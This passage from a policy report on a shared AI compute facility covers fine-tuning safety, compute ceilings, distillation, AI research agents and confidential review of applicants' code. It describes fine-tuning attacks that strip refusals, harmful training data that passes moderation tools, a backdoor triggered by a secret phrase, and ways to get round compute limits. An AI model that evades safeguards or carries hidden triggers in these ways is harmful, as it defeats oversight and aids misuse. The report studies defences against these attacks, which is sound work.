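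OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, but it assumed an attacker much better equipped than most. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training sets were small and that they did not fine-tune the rival open models, so those models' scores may understate their worst case. The result probably applies best to parent models that have already had a lot of training. A weaker parent, or one trained on good private data in a narrow field, could gain more from fine-tuning.

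### Choosing which models to host

The facility's first control is its choice of parent models. It should avoid taking them straight from public download sites, where third parties have fine-tuned many of the models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training. The facility could instead host versions directly from the original developers and test each one itself.

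The facility could also prefer models whose developers removed hazardous text before training. A model that never learned hazardous material is harder to misuse through fine-tuning than one trained not to discuss it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on ordinary data and on data without documents about dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using 300 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given protective training afterwards. Earlier attacks had usually undone such protective training within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the filtered knowledge.

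Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained a filtered model against medical text. Fine-tuning it to match an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in biological models. All these models are small compared with those a facility would want to host, although Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew.

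Limited filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology data sets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were no lower than they would have expected without these changes.

Filtering training data makes a model less useful to a hospital. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on medical exams and did slightly worse in biology. A filter aimed only at dangerous pathogens would remove less medical knowledge, but it could still remove information an infectious-disease doctor needs. The facility could offer filtered models to most users and unfiltered ones to projects that the review board has approved.

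A filtered model can also use hazardous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

### Screening the training data

The second control is to screen the user's training data. Simple filters miss much of the harmful material. Qi and colleagues gave OpenAI's moderation tool 100 openly harmful instructions, and it flagged only 17, whereas GPT-4 flagged all 100. They also wrote ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them. None of the screening tools, including GPT-4, flagged these examples, yet training on them raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst harmfulness grade from zero to 87%.

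Screening catches more attacks when it compares the model before and after fine-tuning as well as examining the training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI system that scored the risk of a fine-tuning job using the data and both versions of the model. The tests covered eight kinds of attack that ordinary content screening misses and five harmless jobs, with 20 audits of each of the 13 models. With all its tools, the system caught 56% of the attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the audits of harmless jobs, compared with 23% when it had only the data.

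The 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models, so a facility with thousands of users could see a very different rate. Some harmless jobs also raised the risk score because they had accidentally weakened the model's safety. An auditor can't easily tell such an accident from an attack, but the facility can ask the user to fix the model without knowing which it was.

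Because staff run the training job, they can also add examples of refusing harmful requests to the user's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these into the 100 harmful examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers given the worst grade fell from 92% to 23%. Adding 1,000 to the ordinary Alpaca data reduced the share from 32% to 22%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. This takes little enough effort to do by default, but it does not replace testing.

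### Testing before and after

Staff should run the same tests on the parent model and the fine-tuned model, because the fine-tuned model's score means little without the parent's to compare it with. Staff need at least one test of whether the model refuses harmful requests and one of what it knows.

A model's refusals can hide its knowledge during testing. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After further training removed its refusals, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. Staff should also test a copy of the new model with its refusals removed, then delete the copy. If the weights will leave the facility, testing that copy is the best way to estimate what a thief or careless recipient could do with them.

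Tests can also miss behaviour that somebody has hidden. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the worst answers to 4% of ordinary requests and to 63% of requests with the phrase. This is a good reason to keep the training data until the audit is finished, since an auditor who finds the phrase there can use it in the tests.

### Whether the new weights may leave

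While a model stays on the facility's machines, staff can filter what goes in and out, investigate odd use and withdraw the model if a new danger emerges. Once the weights have left, there is "no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers should therefore set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones. Several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so the recommendation is inconvenient for their employer.

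Keeping weights on site doesn't stop harmful answers from leaving, and it makes a hospital dependent on the facility's network connection and continued goodwill.

There are options between releasing a fine-tuned model in full and withholding it. Many fine-tuning jobs leave the parent model unchanged and produce a small file of changes, called an adapter. If the parent's weights never leave the facility, a university can take the adapter home without gaining a usable model. If the parent is public, releasing the adapter amounts to releasing the whole model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes publishing most of a model's weights while freezing or encrypting a small part that matters for safety. The proposal does not cover attackers who replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. It could help against casual misuse, but a state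 laboratory could probably get around it.

### When the parent model is already public

All these controls are weaker if the applicant can download the same parent model and fine-tune it elsewhere. The university's job on a model with 70 billion weights needs about 290 chip-hours, which eight rented H100s could finish in a day and a half. Some people wouldn't need to train anything, because others have already stripped the refusals from some open models. Adam Hadley, who runs the group Tech Against Terrorism, reported in CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* that such models had almost no guardrails left.

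The public models have also improved since OpenAI's study. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network. The best open model of June had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The institutes judged that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, poorly defended businesses if someone directed it and provided initial access.

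A refusal by the facility therefore does little to stop a competent applicant with a medium-sized public model. It does more to stop people with little skill, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users won't have the ability or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. It also has more effect for the largest models. Holding a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 H100s, and training it takes more. Compression reduces this, but under MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, few people could fine-tune such a model properly in private. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

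Refusing a job also has a drawback, because an honest hospital that the facility turns away will probably fine-tune the public model on rented chips, where nobody will check whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests. When the parent model is public, the facility should usually approve the job, test the result and help the hospital repair any weakened safeguards. It should still refuse when the purpose is harmful, when the applicant wants to remove safeguards for no good reason, or when the job needs more computing power than the applicant could easily get elsewhere. In those cases, refusing at least keeps the members from contributing to the harm, and staff can warn the applicant's government.

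The argument that "it's public anyway" needs a limit. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than what is already available, could add up to a dangerous level of ability. A facility that compared new models only with public ones could let its users contribute to this gradual increase.

### A hospital's model that knows too much

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public 70-billion-parameter model on its treatment guidelines and anonymised case notes, and wants to run the new model on its own servers. The new model answers clinical questions better than the original and refuses harmful requests just as often. But it scores 84% on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused, while the original scores 81%.

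The first check is whether the rise is real. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives margins of about two points either way for scores like these, so the two models' ranges overlap. But both models answered the same questions, so their answers can be compared question by question, which is a more sensitive test. Suppose only one of them was right on 118 questions, the hospital's model on 78 and the parent on 40. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 tries, so the rise is almost certainly real.

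A higher score doesn't make the model more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, against 25% for guessing, so a model trained on clinical questions may just have become better at multiple-choice exams. Staff can rerun the comparison on the 868 questions that O'Brien's team kept after removing those that other models could answer without reading the question. The gap might shrink to one point, with most of what remains coming from questions about the modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy, which a hospital model ought to know about.

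Staff would then use a harder test, SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider possible weapons. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. If the parent model scored 38% and the hospital's model 39%, the difference would be too small to act on, and the same report found that the five leading models were within one point of each other. But both scores would be above the experts' median, which would be a concern about the parent model whether or not the hospital had applied.

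Finally, staff remove the refusals from a copy and compare it with public models. In the Meta report, two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, score 86% on WMDP-Bio. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI made a similar comparison before releasing those models and found that another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. If the hospital's copy scores no higher than the public models, anyone trying to make a biological weapon would gain nothing by stealing it.

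On these facts, the facility should let the hospital take the weights. It should record the model in its lineage register and require the hospital to keep the weights on its own servers and have the model retested after any further training. Publishing the weights should require a separate application, because patients don't need the weights to be public and nobody could reverse their release.

If the parent were a closed model that existed only at the facility, its weights would be new to the outside world, so the hospital should query the model remotely instead. The file should go to the review board if the gains were mainly in questions about weapons or about making viruses spread more easily, or if the score on the harder test had risen by five points or more. The hospital could use the model on site while it waited for the board.

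## Small-scale research that advances frontier AI

Staff can test a hospital's model before it leaves the facility, but they have no similar test for a research idea. Suppose a doctoral student at the medical university, trying to save chip time, finds a way to train language models with half the compute. Her experiments are small and match their declarations. Once she publishes the method, every developer can use it, and a training run at the facility's compute ceiling produces a model that used to need twice as much compute.

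The Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, is an earlier example with a much larger effect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the researchers who introduced it in 2017 used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all their experiments, on one machine with eight chips. That is 1/25,000 of a 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, and the university's 500 chips could do it in less than four minutes.

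### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year. The usual estimate, a threefold fall, comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. The study covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the large initial training run.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and reached a higher estimate. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach each level fell. Their central estimate is a sixfold reduction a year, but the range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. When they counted only the most efficient models, the estimate rose to about ninefold.

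The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it tracks only the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median estimate is a sixteenfold drop in compute per year. An average that weights the levels by judgement gives a sixtyfold drop.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, which has improved a lot since 2023, while MIRI includes it. A trend fitted to record-setting models is also steeper than one fitted to typical models. Some of the apparent gain may not come from more efficient training, because newer models may have seen the test questions, and many reason at length before answering, which moves compute from training to inference. MIRI treats its own figures cautiously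 and forecasts about a twentyfold gain for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true number is between 2 and 200.

### What a fixed ceiling allows after three years

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a fixed ceiling C allows after t years what would take C × gᵗ with today's methods. For a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and three years, the threefold and sixfold estimates give

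10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ × 6³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶.

The last column of the table shows how long it would take, computing at the ceiling, to match Grok 4's training compute, which outside estimates put at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain | Equivalent ceiling after three years | Years to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 |
| 16× | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 |
| 60× | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 |

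The last two rows are unreliable over three years because they are based on how quickly small models caught up with abilities that larger ones already had, and no existing model is anywhere near 10²⁹ FLOP. Up to the level of Grok 4, though, users of the facility would be catching up with existing models.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Barnett's study is the best evidence that researchers can find better methods without huge runs, so a ceiling may not slow this erosion. He listed 36 pre-training improvements that Meta or DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible under a limit of either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no arithmetic because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some needed many chips to test.

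Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, which restricts research as well as compute, so the result favors his position. He acknowledges that the totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed each method at scale. The compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, a typical method will need around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A compute ceiling might then start to hold back research, although Barnett's totals cover every experiment in a paper and a per-run ceiling applies to each run separately.

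Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, make the strongest case for large experiments. A 2024 study had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed improvements from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain, or less than a hundredfold after adding results from other papers. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data.

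The largest model tested had only 29 million weights, so the 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation. If that figure is roughly right, some of the apparently steady algorithmic progress came from growing budgets, and progress would slow if a treaty froze budgets.

The two studies seem to fit together. The Transformer, which appears in both, was found with little compute, but its full value showed only in large models. Industry researchers cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) say that many other ideas do well in small tests and then fail at scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that small models are unusually sensitive to their settings, so careless tests mislead. With careful tuning, small models are useful for research on model design, but much less so for research on training data. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore let researchers find most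 new methods, and would mainly block the runs that show which ones work at frontier scale.

### Learning from a larger model's answers

Distillation is a less computationally demanding way to get around a compute limit, because it copies abilities from a model that has already been trained. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and a smaller "student" model trains on the answers. Sometimes the student also trains on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which carry more information than the text alone.

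Suppose a user asks a hosted copy of DeepSeek-V3 to write 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, then trains a model with 7 billion weights on them. Writing takes two operations for each of the 37 billion weights the teacher uses per token, and training takes six per weight:

2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ + 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The university's 500 chips could do this in under two hours. Training the teacher took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 2,500 times as much. The student won't match the teacher at everything, and distillation usually spreads existing abilities without creating new ones. But a small model is easier to hide and can run on a few chips.

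The facility can monitor distillation from its own models well, since it can count the tokens each project takes and see whether the same group later trains on them. It could let a hospital distil a narrow medical model while refusing bulk copying of a general one. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-written text a training set may contain, or which models may write it, but methods for proving what data went into a model still need research. None of these measures covers a user who distils a public model elsewhere and brings the data in as ordinary text.

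### AI agents as research staff

Until recently, researchers could use an inference allocation to get useful answers but not to automate much of their research. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools and writing code, now do parts of AI research.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's own measure of how much of its internal AI research and development Claude does. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into 542 categories. Claude researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. No measured task was fully autonomous. The figures are self-reported and rely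 on Claude models to assess Claude's work.

The outside research organisation METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's AI research, using internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR's findings are stronger evidence than Anthropic's index, though they still rely on the company's data.

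Acceleration would erode a compute ceiling faster because yearly gains compound. If agents doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and after three years a 10²⁴ ceiling would be equivalent to one of about 7 × 10²⁶ at the start.

At a pooled facility, a group could do this kind of research with only an inference allocation and a few chips of its own. Suppose it has 100 chips at the facility running a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 10% of their peak speed. The chips would generate about 135,000 tokens a second, enough for 2,700 agents generating 50 tokens a second each. Agents also reread files and wait for results, so assume the real number is a tenth of that, or 270 agents working day and night. The agents could run their experiments on 16 H100s in the group's own laboratory, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites. Those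 chips can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, ten times the amount that sufficed for half of Barnett's list. The group could fill out its application truthfully, because the job is inference, and the training ceiling doesn't apply to inference.

Such a group could probably achieve less than Anthropic's experience suggests. Anthropic has enormous clusters for testing ideas, and its fastest gains came with models it had not released. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

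The facility can choose to host models that are poor at AI research, although Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. It can also use classifiers to check the agents' work for new training methods. AI companies already use classifiers to detect other forbidden uses, but users can disguise their work. A simpler rule would require approval for any project that runs more than, say, 20 agents at once on work that the user describes as software or machine learning, a number that doctors asking questions would never reach.

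### Lowering the ceiling

The most direct response is to divide the ceiling by the yearly gain each year. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall after three years to 3.7 × 10²² at a threefold rate, or 4.6 × 10²¹ at a sixfold one. The university's more ambitious plan, to train on 100 billion tokens of medical papers, needs 4 × 10²² FLOP and would exceed the ceiling in both cases. The largest of the 300 protein models, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, would be allowed only at the threefold rate.

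This response leaves every research topic open, which is its main attraction for academics. The improvements that justify the cut help honest users too, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small users would still lose. Over 11 years, they put the gain at no more than 100-fold for small models, or about 1.5-fold a year, and at 22,000-fold for large models, or about 2.5-fold a year. A university working at small scale would therefore lose compute faster than its methods improved. Exempting models that can do only one job, such as forecasting crops, would remove much of the harm.

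The facility can enforce a falling ceiling on its own machines, but the limits outside would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues point out that the minimum size of cluster inspectors must monitor would shrink at the same rate. If the limits fell threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would be less than one H100 after three years. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

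### A list of restricted topics

Scher and colleagues therefore restrict the research itself. Their 2025 draft treaty lists four kinds of work:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose models, or dramatically reduce the compute they need
- ways of training across scattered machines that would escape monitoring, or that developers designed to evade the compute thresholds
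- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Under the draft treaty, an international office would sort the work into controlled research, which states must monitor, and prohibited research. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply chips for it, so the facility would break the treaty by running it. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

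The doctoral student's case shows how hard the boundary is to apply. Her project is medical, which the draft encourages, but her discovery would halve the cost of training any language model. The office would decide whether that counts as "dramatic," and she could not have asked it before she made the discovery. The draft would have states set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. If the office then prohibited her method, she could neither publish nor teach it. The ban on training across scattered sites would also stop work that could help poor universities pool the few chips they have.

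Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a compute limit fails without such restrictions. They cite American precedents, not all of them encouraging. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this automatic secrecy violates free speech. Until 1996, the government also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on encryption, which now protects online payments.

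Enforcement would be weakest for research that needs the least compute. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, interviews and automated code review, but considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable. He still expects a ban to deter most people, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, a figure he calls speculative. He warns that governments could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In a facility shared by rivals, one member could accuse another's best laboratory of forbidden work and have inspectors go through its notebooks.

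A narrower rule would let researchers look for new methods but restrict how they use them. In the draft, inspectors check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. The facility could apply that check to runs above 10²² FLOP and let users try anything in smaller ones. The student could then develop and publish her method, but nobody could use it in a large run at the facility until the review board had considered what it would do for general-purpose models. Staff could enforce this by reading the training code on the facility's machines. The rule would need a looser treaty than MIRI's and would do nothing about hidden clusters. But if the largest gains appear only at scale, it would restrict the runs that matter most.

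### Reviewing publications

The facility could instead ask users to submit papers on training methods before publishing them. Scher suggests that automated classifiers could do most of the screening. AI developers already withhold such findings voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's report, and McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

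His two reasons are hard to separate, and a facility's reviewers would face the same difficulty. If they suppress an academic's method that a large company already uses in private, the company keeps its advantage over everyone else. A ban on publishing would also hurt doctoral students most, because they need papers to find jobs. Breaches of such a ban are easy to notice, but a new method may be a few lines of code that a researcher can explain over lunch. Biologists had a similar problem in 2012, when the NSABB found no lawful way to share sensitive details with only some scientists.

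A short delay would be easier to defend. If a paper reports a large reduction in the compute needed for general-purpose models, the facility could delay publication for up to 60 days to adjust the ceiling and test the method before others adopt it.

### Accepting part of the leak

The last option is to let small-scale research continue and treat the ceiling as a way to gain time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With a threefold gain from better methods, that is equivalent to fifteenfold growth a year. A fixed ceiling would stop the growth in compute but not the gains from better methods. After three years, the best legal model would be equivalent to one trained today with 27 times the compute the ceiling allows. Without a ceiling, the growth would be about 3,400-fold.

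This option places no burden on academics and needs no enforcement beyond the ceiling. However, the ceiling gradually stops working, and a single discovery can erase years of the delay it provides. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of average progress.

A pool could accept that some research that advances frontier AI will get through in runs below 10²² FLOP, require approval for the methods used in larger runs, and lower that limit when tests on new models show unexpected gains. It should run those tests every few months once hosted agents can do useful AI research, because all the estimates above come from years when people did most of the research.

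## Protecting applicants' code, data and model weights

Reviewers have to read an applicant's code to approve the training methods used in large runs, and for many applicants that code is the most valuable thing they own. A start-up may have little else to sell. A national laboratory may expect a reviewer from a rival state to report what they see to their government, and the medical university has a duty to keep patients' records private. The facility has to ask for enough information for staff to understand the jobs they approve, but if it asks for too much, the applicants with the best methods will stay away, and those are the methods staff have most reason to see.

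### Four levels of disclosure

| What staff see | What they can conclude | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as chip-hours, power draw and network traffic | How big the job is and whether it is probably training | Which data it uses and what it is for |
| A signed description of the model, data, code and planned compute | Whether the facility would allow the job if the description is true | Whether it is true |
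| Test results on the finished model | What the model can do and what it refuses to do | How the applicant made it, and any behaviour the tests missed |
| The full code and data | Whether the job matches its description and uses a new training method | What the applicant will do with the result |

Metadata exposes very little, and the facility records it anyway. The signed description is more useful if it includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Nobody can work out the code from the fingerprint, but if the job later looks suspicious, staff can ask for the code, recalculate the fingerprint and check whether this is the program the applicant signed for. A dishonest applicant therefore can't alter the program before handing it over without staff noticing, and most honest applicants never have to show their code.

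Screening by test results protects an applicant's methods well, but the results arrive too late to prevent the run. The facility can still use them to block a release.

A sensible default would be to require metadata and a signed description from every applicant, and to test models that leave the site or come close to the ceiling. Staff would ask for full code only when a run exceeds 10²² FLOP, when nobody can explain a mismatch, or when the review board needs it.

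### What confidential computing can prove

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or on its way across a network. A computer normally has to decrypt data to work on them, and whoever runs the computer can then read them. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor keeps a program and its data in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check what software is running inside. Ansari describes the main parts as they exist on Nvidia's H100. A typical check works roughly like this:

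1. At the factory, the maker fuses a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, carries the maker's signature.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. Engineers call this the measurement.
4. The verifier, who might be the applicant, sends a random number. The hardware signs the number together with the measurement, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
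5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurement matches the software both sides approved.
6. Only then does the applicant send the key that decrypts its code and data.

The verifier learns which program is running on a genuine chip, but not whether that program is safe. The facility therefore gains most when the approved program is the screening test. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models this way, so that only code approved by both sides can run and neither side sees the other's secrets. The medical university could put its training data in a protected area with a program that searches for pathogen genomes and toxicity tables and returns only yes or no. The output has to be that short because a program allowed to return a page of text could leak a page of the university's data.

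Such a program finds only what its developers thought to look for. Qi and colleagues' ten innocent-looking examples got past every screening tool the researchers tried and would probably get past this one too.

The hardware has limits. According to Ansari, who relies on older sources here, the protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Intel's earlier version for ordinary processors was breached repeatedly. Researchers also showed in 2025 that attackers with physical access can defeat this kind of hardware. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against such attackers, so the practical remedy is to keep them away from the machines. This gives some reassurance to applicants worried about other users, but not to those worried about the people who run the facility.

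Attestation also requires everyone to trust the chip maker. In a worldwide pool, a Chinese applicant would rely on keys that an American company installed. Ansari cites a proposal to base the security processor on open-source designs that anyone can audit, but auditing the design would not show whether somebody kept a copy of the keys.

### What weapons inspectors may see

Arms inspectors have handled the same conflict for decades, mostly with written rules and plastic sheeting over sensitive equipment. When states were deciding whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, some feared that inspections would expose their industrial secrets. The United States offered to accept inspections too, to show that they would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American commentary, calls this offer critical to winning over countries such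 as Germany and Japan. A pool could likewise put incumbents' jobs through the same review as everyone else's.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the model agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Under these agreements, a state can keep its most sensitive designs on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to read them there. The agency may not share what it learns with any state, but it may give its Board of Governors specific details that the board needs. That exception is a weakness because the board's members are governments. At a compute facility, the governing council should get case summaries but never an applicant's code.

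The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed procedure, known as managed access. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors responding to an accusation start with the least intrusive methods that will work. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present or absent, much like the yes-or-no program above. It may also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid isn't part of a violation. No real accusation tested this procedure in the convention's first 25 years.

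Random selection would work well for a facility's data checks. If 1% of the records in a data set are forbidden, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Random selection works badly for code, because a few lines can matter more than the rest. If the forbidden part is in one of 40 files and the reviewer opens eight at random, the chance of finding it is 20%.

The duty to offer other proof is the rule most worth copying. An applicant that hides part of its code could let staff run that part on test inputs and compare the results with the applicant's description of it. If the applicant can't offer convincing proof, the facility can decline the job.

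Some secrets will be off limits to reviewers under any procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets plant operators show classified documents to IAEA inspectors only under a specific authorisation, which does not cover "Restricted Data", the legal category that includes weapons design. If a government forbids an applicant to show its code, the facility should keep that applicant's runs below the size at which a person must review the code.

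### Reviewers who remember what they read

Reviewers may remember confidential details after they return an applicant's documents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, addresses this problem with contracts. Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose has no end date. The confidentiality policy of OPCW (2019) counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, whatever the intention. Mishandling information in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation even if no information is disclosed. A facility could adopt both rules, so that a reviewer who photographs a screen commits a violation even if no one else sees the picture.

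OPCW's penalties would be harder to copy. It can censure former staff, refuse to employ them again and take away benefits such as savings in its provident fund. In serious cases, its head can lift their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The facility's outside reviewers would work for it less than five hours a week and would have no career or savings there to lose. Member states would need to make such leaks a crime under their own laws before reviewers see any files.

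Recusal and cooling-off periods reduce reviewers' temptation to misuse applicants' code. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps nationals of both the accusing and the accused state off the inspection team. For a company, the closest equivalent to a hostile state is a competitor, including a reviewer's former employer. Because methods in this field date quickly, a two-year wait seems reasonable before a reviewer may read the code of a former employer's rivals. The same wait should apply before a reviewer joins a competitor of a firm whose code they have read. The facility can pay its own engineers while they wait, but part-time experts would not accept a rule that barred them from much of their profession. The facility should therefore have its own engineers review full code whenever it can.

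Applicants also need a way to object to the people who may see their work. The OPCW tells a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. Under the IAEA's additional protocol, which widens inspectors' access, a state has three months to reject an inspector, after which silence counts as consent. The facility would keep each file's reviewers secret, so applicants would instead object to people on the published list of board members. On a board of 30, three objections without reasons would be fair, and further ones should need evidence. Without a limit, an applicant could exclude every expert capable of finding fault. The IAEA's board can similarly take up a state's repeated refusals.

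The existing models give applicants the least protection on liability. The convention exempts OPCW from liability for leaks by its own staff. A 20-member commission, with four people from each of five regions, can consider disputes between a member state and the organisation over breaches, but a company would have to persuade its government to take up the case. These arrangements would do little for a start-up whose only asset had been leaked.

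A compensation fund would be better. Suppose reviewers handle 400 referred files a year, and one leak every ten years costs an applicant €20 million. The fund would then need €2 million a year, or €5,000 a file, which is almost as much as the review itself costs. The leak rate and the size of the loss are guesses, but members should pay for the fund either way, because they insist on reading the code.

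### Theft by the host state or the staff

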